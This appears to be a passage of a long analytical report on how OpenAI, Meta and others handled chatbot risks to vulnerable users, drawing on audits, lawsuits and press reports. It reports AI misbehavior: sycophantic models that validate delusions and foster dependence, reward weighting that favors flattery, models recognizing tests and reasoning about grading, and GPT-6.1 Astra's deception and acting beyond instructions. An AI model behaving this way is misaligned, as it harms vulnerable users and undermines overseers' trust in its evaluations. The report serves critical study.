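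OpenAI left out the starting rates, but a rate of safe replies that rose by half can't have started above two-thirds. So before the change, at least a third of ChatGPT's replies in the long suicide and self-harm tests must have been unsafe. (If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, at least half were.) Only seven months earlier, the company had reported better than 95% reliability in long conversations. Both figures can be right, because the tests were different and both used deliberately hard cases. But a reader of the first announcement could easily have thought that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem of long conversations.

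The persistence of this failure is evidence that it is hard to fix. OpenAI was under intense public pressure and had hundreds of clinicians to consult, yet it still had a large gap to close in 2026. The delay in carrying warnings between conversations is harder to excuse. ChatGPT had been able to use earlier chats to personalize its replies since April 2025, but for the next 13 months it had no dedicated way to carry forward the fact that a user had talked about dying.

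The summaries also seem to have little effect on the quality of ordinary replies, since OpenAI found no meaningful preference between those written with and without them. Across more than 4,000 checks, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a healthy person as suicidal in several later chats. The system covers self-harm and violence, so it would not have helped Brooks, whose danger was a growing delusion.

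### What outsiders found in GPT-5 and its rivals

Outside testers confirmed part of OpenAI's account. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the user's symptoms instead of only recommending a crisis line. She called some of its recommendations "truly beautifully done". But GPT-5 couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Common Sense Media also credited ChatGPT with better crisis detection but warned that it became less safe as conversations went on.

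The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI to study emotional attachment also tested GPT-5. It found significant improvement in conversations that imitated mental health crises, but the model still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. By contrast, OpenAI's own estimates from real conversations show the largest improvement in emotional reliance.

A wider test that November suggests long conversations were a problem across the industry. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the same partners tested ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions, using teenage accounts where the companies offered them. Anthropic requires users to be adults, so Claude had no special protections for teenagers. The testers tried isolated prompts, then longer conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually.

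All four chatbots often replied suitably to clear, isolated prompts, and they had become significantly better at handling explicit talk of suicide. In longer conversations they missed what the testers called "breadcrumbs", small signs that together pointed to a crisis. They were distracted by side issues, offered medical explanations for what a psychiatrist would treat as an emergency, and kept giving general advice when they should have referred the user to a person.

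A weakness shared by four competing companies is less likely to come from one company's poor management or business model. But Common Sense Media thinks the companies had concentrated on suicide prevention and neglected conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis. If so, some of the shared failure reflects shared priorities. The chatbots' strong single replies also suggest this, because companies improved what the public was watching most closely.

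Tests of delusion had similar results. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, in which a simulated user's delusion develops over 12 steps. The tested language models tended to support the delusions, help with harmful plans and do too little to steer users towards safety. The researchers blame sycophancy, and argue that if a model can reinforce a delusion in 12 steps, real conversations that last for weeks are probably worse. The later finding that delusional replies became more common with each extra 100 messages supports this argument. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few scenarios to say much about particular kinds of delusion.

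Models differ enough in performance to show that much of the harm was avoidable. When Meta's researchers gave models a short profile of the user, some became much more sycophantic, but Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. Those models differ greatly in ability, so effort doesn't explain the whole gap. Gemini is stronger evidence, because Google updated it after Luke Nicholls's tests and Nicholls thinks the newer model is safer.

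### The audit of ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, classifiers and settings that ChatGPT applies to accounts it predicts belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI had a year after the Raine lawsuit to work on teenage safety before this launch, so ChatGPT for Teens is a fairer test of the company's ability to protect teenagers than anything from 2025.

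The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the most detailed outside test of the product. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from industry, including companies whose products it assesses. It had already run its teenage safety tests on ChatGPT between July 13 and August 17, before the product launched, and it repeated them after the launch, between August 25 and September 28. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them in each period.

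The testers sent the 390 distinct prompts about mental health from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource.

| What ChatGPT's reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
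| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in about one in four of these cases, both before and after the launch. The shares in which it did offer one, 77% and 74%, differ by about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The 10-point falls are less likely to be chance. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 64% to 32% on psychosis prompts. On suicide and self-harm prompts, they fell from 88% to 77%, though ChatGPT offered some resource 88% of the time in both periods.

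The Youth AI Safety Institute wants chatbots to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, because it considers vigilance more important than precision when a miss can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short of that rate for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. Its referrals were also badly targeted. It named a hotline in 58% of the replies about substance use that warranted a resource, up from 4%, and it offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them.

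Clinical reviewers judged much of the content of the replies sound and some of it better than before the launch. ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum calorie target, recognized physical danger signs, and repeatedly told her to see a pediatrician and tell her mother. It generally didn't supply methods of self-harm, and it refused explicit sexual role-play. But replies to the same prompts had become harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade level to a tenth-grade one. They also contained fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every crisis reply included at least one, usually a safety check such as whether the user felt faint, but afterwards 13% did.

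### The parental alerts that didn't arrive

OpenAI promises to alert a linked parent when it detects certain high-risk conversations, and aims to do so within an hour. To test what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Testers posed as four teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who harmed herself, and two who had eating disorders. They disclosed the problem explicitly from the first few messages and kept talking for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

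The institute's longer tests produced four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account, and psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. The parent got two alerts, the first three hours after the first serious disclosure and the second three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious, which produced two more alerts. Those arrived within an hour of testing on the topic, so the system may have become faster. But neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the teenager kept talking about self-harm and disordered eating.

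OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated a help page to explain this. A spokesperson said in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. Some of the institute's new accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, and the institute stood by its conclusion that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a disclosure is.

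The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of worrying conversations, but they had also been in use for much longer than any three-hour delay. Only results from new accounts linked for more than three hours can distinguish the two explanations, and the institute doesn't say how many of these there were. A better test would be to link an account, use it for homework for a month and then disclose a crisis. If this produced no alert, OpenAI's explanation would be wrong.

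The linking delay is hardly reassuring, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the very evening their child is in danger, and OpenAI's help page didn't warn parents of the gap until the audit. The institute reports that some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users, and false alarms are less of a problem for them, but they show that a fast alert is possible.

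A missing alert isn't always a mistake. One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old called Amara, lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure here too. A human reviewer might reasonably have hesitated to send one, or looked for somebody else to call.

OpenAI disputed other findings, telling Fried that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the test period. If that is a count rather than a rate, it could have risen because more teenagers were using ChatGPT or because it was offering hotlines to people who didn't need them, as it did with ADHD. To rule out these explanations, OpenAI would need to publish the share of serious conversations in which a hotline appeared.

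The institute also tested whether ChatGPT would detect teenagers who had registered as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They discussed puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework, and eventually stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never turned on the teenage protections. OpenAI says its system deliberately combines several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some weaker protections in the meantime. The test was too short to show that the system never works, but Fowler, who works with the institute, says even seven days is a long time for a child to use the adult version.

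### Failures that needed no research

Some of the problems in the audit look like ordinary product mistakes. Break reminders, which OpenAI's researchers had wanted since their study with MIT, appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats with more than 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours sending close to 400 messages in several shorter chats never saw one. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than the time a teenager spends on ChatGPT, a problem that a timer could fix.

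In another test, a teenager described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and getting secret messages, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT suggested talking to an adult but deleted the disclosures from its memory. The deletion would weaken any safeguard that relied on that memory.

During a different conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask the user which of two responses they preferred. Developers can use such choices in preference training, but someone losing touch with reality is a bad judge of which reply is better. The app also asked for an App Store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating.

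OpenAI had also promised that the teenage version would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and similar subjects before and after the launch, and most replies were functionally identical. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably recommended talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when it came from attachment to ChatGPT.

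Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Fried that the launch felt like "a marketing announcement" without the engineering to back it up. Siegel had no access to OpenAI's planning, but his criticism has some support, because OpenAI announced alerts for eating disorders on August 18 and didn't launch them until September 10. All of this suggests that nobody with enough authority had tried the product as a distressed teenager would before it went out, and it isn't strong evidence that the problems are hard.

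### What scripted tests miss

The institute acknowledges that its before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the teenage settings from the effect of any change OpenAI made to the underlying model between July and late September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, in the middle of the second round of tests. The institute also didn't measure how often its scorers agreed, and earlier studies found that clinicians can disagree a great deal about replies to suicidal users.

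Testers use chatbots differently from real users. The account that sent 990 prompts covered 13 clinical conditions in a few weeks, which no real 13-year-old would do. A safeguard that uses an account's history might respond more strongly to this one, or might classify its contradictory stories as fiction. Real teenagers also go quiet, change the subject and come back a month later. A scripted test can't reproduce this behavior because its prompts are written in advance.

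Memory makes this worse because someone who has used ChatGPT for a year may have given it hundreds of personal details, and its earlier replies may have encouraged a belief or an attachment long before anything looked dangerous. Psychosis-bench tests a model over only 12 steps. Even the institute's hour-long conversations began on accounts with no history, so they can't show how ChatGPT treats a user it has been flattering for months.

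Models may also recognize that they are being tested. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests, which check whether a model does only what it is authorized to do. In some cases, the model's written reasoning includes how it will be graded. OpenAI doesn't report the same problem in its mental health tests, but an obviously invented suicidal teenager could plausibly cause it. If models behave better when they suspect a test, good scores are less reliable than bad ones. ChatGPT's failures in the institute's tests would still be valid evidence, and it could perform worse with real teenagers.

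Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing models on real conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent chats with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply. Automated graders then estimated how often the new model would break the rules in ordinary use. Because the users in those chats were responding to the earlier model, this method can detect a bad reply at the end of a delusional spiral, but not whether the new model would have let the spiral begin.

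## What developers chose when safety and use conflicted

A test protects users only if managers act on a bad result, even when the product is popular. OpenAI and Meta have both overridden or set aside warnings about products that people liked, and they usually changed course only after the riskier choice had begun to hurt the company. OpenAI has also made some choices that risked its growth.

### The launch of HH

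For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

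Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand. A team member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account in a post-mortem a week after the launch. It wrote that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery on Slack but didn't report it as a formal finding. The difference matters because a manager has less reason to stop a launch over an odd tone than over a warning that the model flatters people.

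OpenAI could have kept the March version, which was already ChatGPT's default, while staff looked into the complaint, or it could have run a longer A/B test or retrained HH. Waiting would have delayed some improvements without taking anything away from users. OpenAI launched HH anyway, citing "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The company hasn't revealed who approved the launch, which Georgetown Law listed as an open question.

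In OpenAI's defense, it expected the update to be fairly subtle, and without a release test for sycophancy it had only a few people's impressions to weigh against user data. But OpenAI asks experts to try each model by hand because they may notice problems that its tests and user data miss. Their review can't serve that purpose if good user data can always outweigh their doubts.

### How the training went wrong

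According to the post-mortem, HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. For the feedback, OpenAI added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training scores each reply by a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering reply, while user feedback scores the flattering reply two points above the correction. If user feedback has weight w, the flattering reply's overall advantage is

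2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

so training favors flattery once w passes one-third. Now suppose that w starts at 25%, and that each of three changes has the same effect as raising it by three percentage points. Any one change brings w to 28%, and training still favors the correction. All three bring it to 34%, and training favors flattery. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

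These numbers are invented, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But the explanation fits what Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned about the later investigation, in which staff concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. It also lends some support to the argument that sycophancy is hard to control. It doesn't excuse the launch, because OpenAI could have tested the combined model for flattery without knowing which part had caused it.

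### Why OpenAI went back to GG

Users noticed the flattery at once. HH told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Georgetown Law cites a worse case, in which a user reported hearing radio signals through the walls after stopping their medication, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

OpenAI completed the launch of HH on a Friday and decided by Sunday to withdraw it, even though the A/B results had favored it. But the company replaced HH with the version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

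An older version might have flattered people less, but GG was better at math, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. It could measure them, but it still had no release test for how much GG flattered people. In the post-mortem, OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced responses". This was true only compared with HH, and Allan Brooks's delusion began the following month.

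OpenAI's decision to restore GG is harder to defend than its launch of HH, because its chief executive had already publicly called GG sycophantic by then. When the company launched HH, its managers may not have understood what the testers were noticing.

OpenAI's first public statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, partly treated it as a matter of taste. The company wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. That is a good reason to let people choose a chattier or drier assistant, but it has little bearing on how a chatbot should answer someone who has stopped taking their medication.

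In the post-mortem, OpenAI also promised to treat behavioral problems, including deception and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would rely on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B results looked good. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged to have them independently verified.

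### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI took a commercial risk for safety in August 2025, when it made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default in ChatGPT and tried to withdraw GPT-4o entirely. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says GPT-4o was credited with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. A company that cared only about use would have been reluctant to replace it with a less warm model.

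Many users were furious, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had asked for more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for a transition period, since suddenly removing a chatbot that people depend on can also hurt them. It could have restored the model for three months and announced an end date. Instead, Altman promised in October to keep it available to paying adults. At the same event, he described it as "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

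Most ChatGPT users were still better off than before August, because they got the safer model by default. But anyone who paid could keep using GPT-4o, and those who did probably included many of the people most attached to it.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries what it contained. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

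The memo is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's managers thought safety was losing them users. It doesn't show that they were right, since rivals' products were also improving. The 5% target didn't require staff to weaken safeguards, since they could have pursued it with faster replies or better image tools. But a team with a numerical target for use and no equally firm target for safety will tend to resolve close calls in favor of use. It is unclear from public accounts whether the memo also set a safety target.

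In the middle of the same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier. Gizmodo links this loosening to the Code Orange, although the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other. Altman had some evidence for his claim in OpenAI's newly released October update, but ratings by the company's own clinicians suggested that about half or more of GPT-4o's bad replies remained after the update.

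OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 Instant was friendlier but scored slightly lower on mental health and emotional reliance, though the extra warmth may not have caused the drop. OpenAI couldn't have seen this kind of result in April, but this time it chose to accept the lower scores and release the model.

In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback of the kind that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Using them had also increased daily users so much that one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

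*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli containing more of the Journal's article, describes a training method known inside OpenAI as LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o's success led engineers to keep relying on them. Early versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

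The last finding makes LUPO an unusually clear case of a conflict between safety and use. OpenAI could say that it was keeping GG because the model was better at math, but LUPO's main benefit seems to have been that people liked the chatbot more and used it more often. This has some value to users, who enjoy a pleasant assistant.

Altman's instruction differed from the April mistake because by December OpenAI was checking new models for bad replies, which can make a risky training method safer to use. But the A/B tests it had reported on a month earlier were too small to measure rare bad replies well, so it needed larger tests if it wanted to use more of these signals.

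### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now had the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for the model because only paying subscribers could choose it. If, hypothetically, 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The Decoder points out that 0.1% of users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

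OpenAI left another reason out of its announcement. Officials said in internal meetings that they had difficulty containing GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives, the Journal reported. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. A California judge had also just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone.

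More than 20,000 people signed petitions opposing or related to GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that getting rid of it was "evil". A former family therapist feared that losing it could lead to suicides. Users complained that GPT-5.2 was colder and more guarded, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had left GPT-4o available to software developers, so people with some technical skill could still use it.

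Nobody can precisely weigh Estrella's account against the 300 cases. Some people who felt that GPT-4o had saved them may have been right, and OpenAI removed it with about two weeks' notice. But OpenAI had a safer model that could do most of the same work, and it couldn't reliably tell which users GPT-4o was helping and which it was drawing into a delusion.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February despite the anger of its most devoted users. It had given in to them in August, when the model's popularity mattered more to the company. By February, few people used the model, its replacements were friendlier, and the lawsuits were multiplying. The decision was probably right, but OpenAI had much less to lose than it would have had six months earlier.

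### Adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The announcement surprised his staff. OpenAI had introduced its council on wellbeing and AI hours before the announcement, and the company said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users.

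OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council on its planned erotic mode for ChatGPT in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the restrictions. One member, thinking of users who had grown attached to ChatGPT and later killed themselves, feared that it could become a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had told the council that it would go ahead anyway.

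Some employees also worried that users might become compulsive, seek increasingly extreme material, or neglect real relationships. In January, OpenAI fired its vice president of product policy, who had opposed the plan, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. According to TechSpot, the dismissal wasn't due to any issues she had raised, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI punished dissent.

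The mode also relied on software that guessed users' ages, which at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, though many of them would never have looked for erotica. OpenAI responded that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. But OpenAI could have required identity documents for this feature alone, so adults who refused to show them would have lost access only to erotica.

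OpenAI delayed the launch of erotic ChatGPT from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers retrained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

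OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. It also said it was refocusing on other products, TechSpot reported. By September the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council got the outcome it wanted but may have had little influence on it. Its unanimous objection in January didn't change the plan, and OpenAI gave up on the erotica feature two months later, when it had become difficult to build and unattractive to investors. The decision is also evidence against greed as the whole explanation, because Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal.

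### Meta's chatbots and minors

Meta faced a similar choice about its AI companions, chatbots that play characters on its social networks. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's official guidelines called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said the guidelines were wrong and that it was changing its policies.

A lawsuit has since revealed some of what happened inside Meta. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. In November 2025 he won the right to include records about its chatbots, over Meta's objection that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible", according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story in DZRH News, describes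 a selection of internal emails and messages that the state filed and that became public in January 2026.

In early 2024, around the time Meta released its AI companions, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that offering adults romantic characters who were under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these characters. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become the main thing teenagers did with the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

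Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have accepted some restrictions and rejected others. One employee reported that he wanted to keep explicit conversations away from at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. But according to the summary of a meeting that February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off. The managers in charge of Meta's AI had refused, calling it a "Mark decision".

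Torrez alleges that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's advice and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said, correctly, that even these documents show Zuckerberg ordering restrictions on explicit chatbots and underage characters. The filing also contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, and employees sometimes cite their boss's wishes to win an argument.

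Stone's reply doesn't address the parental controls, which are the most revealing part of the dispute. Meta didn't need a classifier, a clinical study or an estimate of prevalence to let parents turn a chatbot off. Its safety staff had identified the problem and argued for a simple remedy, but they lacked the authority to get it built. The evidence about motive is weaker, because although Clegg's email suggests that Meta expected teenagers to use the companions for sexual conversations, the reason recorded at the meeting was a principle rather than a usage figure.

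That principle is also an odd reason to refuse parents a choice. In April 2026, Meta told Fortune (2026) that the changes New Mexico wanted would "infringe on parental rights and stifle free expression".

Evidence from the trial suggests that the restrictions Meta did adopt worked badly. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* describes internal tests in which the chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time. Developers often write such tests to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary conversations may be much lower, but nearly 70% is still very high for a harm that nobody at Meta would defend.

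In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version. That went much further than the switch for parents its staff had asked for 22 months earlier.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's clearest decision to put safety first came in September 2026, but it concerned a different kind of harm. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to head of safety systems Saachi Jain, the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

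In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a major release, at least when executives support them. It also partly keeps the promise OpenAI made after HH, since deception was one of the problems the company had said could block a launch.

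But a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Companies don't want an AI agent that lies to them while managing their files, so safety and sales favored roughly the same decision. Flattery is harder for a company to give up because customers like it. The *Astra* decision is therefore only weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that raised user retention and made a few users more delusional.

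### What leaked disputes can and can't show

Most of these stories became public because someone was unhappy. If a safety team objects to a feature and managers quietly drop it, nobody has much reason to call a reporter or file a lawsuit. Suppose the safety team wins 80 of 100 such disputes at a company. If half of the 20 losses leak but only one in 20 of the wins does, the public will hear about 10 losses and four wins. The company will seem to overrule its safety staff 71% of the time, rather than 20%.

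Companies also distort the record in their own favor when they publicize their cautious decisions or describe a commercial retreat as research. The known cases therefore can't show how often OpenAI or Meta puts use ahead of safety. Very little has leaked from Google or Anthropic about comparable disputes, which could mean that they make better choices or that they are better at preventing leaks.

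The details of these decisions are more informative than their number. OpenAI itself admitted that it launched HH because users liked it, so the evidence for that motive doesn't depend on a disgruntled source. In the later cases, the main argument for caution was available well before the company acted on it. OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's dangers when it restored the model in August, and Meta's staff had asked for parental controls in March 2024. The arguments hadn't changed much by the time the companies acted, but the riskier choices had become less profitable or harder to defend.

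This pattern fits the revenue explanation fairly well. It fits the weak authority explanation even better, because at both companies the people who raised concerns could only try to persuade someone else. OpenAI's promise to block launches over personality problems was meant to change that. Outsiders know of no launch it has since blocked over flattery or emotional reliance, though there may have been some. OpenAI could show that its promise works by publishing a list of the releases it has delayed or changed for those reasons.

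## Whether lawsuits, laws and outside audits speed up repairs

OpenAI and Meta have tended to change course once a risky choice began to hurt them, so stronger consequences for harming users should speed up repairs. Lawsuits and laws seem to have sped up some simple repairs, such as parental controls. There is less evidence that they have improved how chatbots handle long delusional conversations. Lawsuits and laws can also give a company a reason not to look for harm at all.

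### What came before each fix

| Fix | Date | Early report of the harm | Legal pressure just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls for ChatGPT | September 29, 2025 | October 2024, in the Garcia suit | Raine suit (August 26); Federal Trade Commission inquiry (September 11) |
| Better responses to distress in ChatGPT | October 3, 2025 | 2020, in an OpenAI employee's tests | The same suit and inquiry |
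| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | Announced October 29, 2025 | October 2024, in the Garcia suit | California's SB 243, signed October 13 |
| Age prediction in ChatGPT | January 20, 2026 | October 2024, in the Garcia suit | Seven suits (November 6); SB 243 took effect January 1 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 18, 2026 | October 2024, in the Garcia suit | Florida's suit and a subpoena from several states (June) |

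Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character.AI. Although the suit concerned one company's product, it gave every developer notice that a teenager's attachment to a chatbot could end in death.

ChatGPT's parental controls are the most suggestive case of a lawsuit speeding up a repair. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for nearly three years without them, and released them 34 days after Adam Raine's parents sued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its list of planned safeguards on the day of the suit. OpenAI was already describing parental controls as coming soon, so it had probably started work on them. The suit may have brought forward the release, or only the announcement.

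The rest of the sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, because legal events were frequent. About a dozen major suits, inquiries and laws concerning chatbots or children's safety online came in the 59 weeks between late August 2025 and mid-October 2026. If their timing had been random, a fix released on any given day would have had about an 87% chance of following one of them within ten weeks, even if the company had ignored them all. The chance of all five fixes doing so would have been about half.

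A death can also lead to both a lawsuit and a repair. Within a few months, relatives find the chat log, reporters call the company, staff are horrified, and lawyers file a complaint, so the company might have made the same repair without the lawsuit. Age prediction also had a commercial purpose, since OpenAI needed it for its planned adult mode.

Two of OpenAI's most important repairs came before anyone had sued it over a suicide. It withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025 after public mockery and released the safer GPT-5 model 19 days before the Raine suit. Bad publicity was apparently enough to prompt the first repair and may have contributed to the second.

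A law with a fixed starting date would provide a better test, because the date doesn't depend on the latest scandal. If several companies added the same feature shortly before that date, including some that had received little criticism, the law would be the likely cause. Internal emails could also show why a company acted when it did, and lawsuits are one of the few ways for outsiders to get them.

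### The families' suits

In their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI let the conversations continue because it put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

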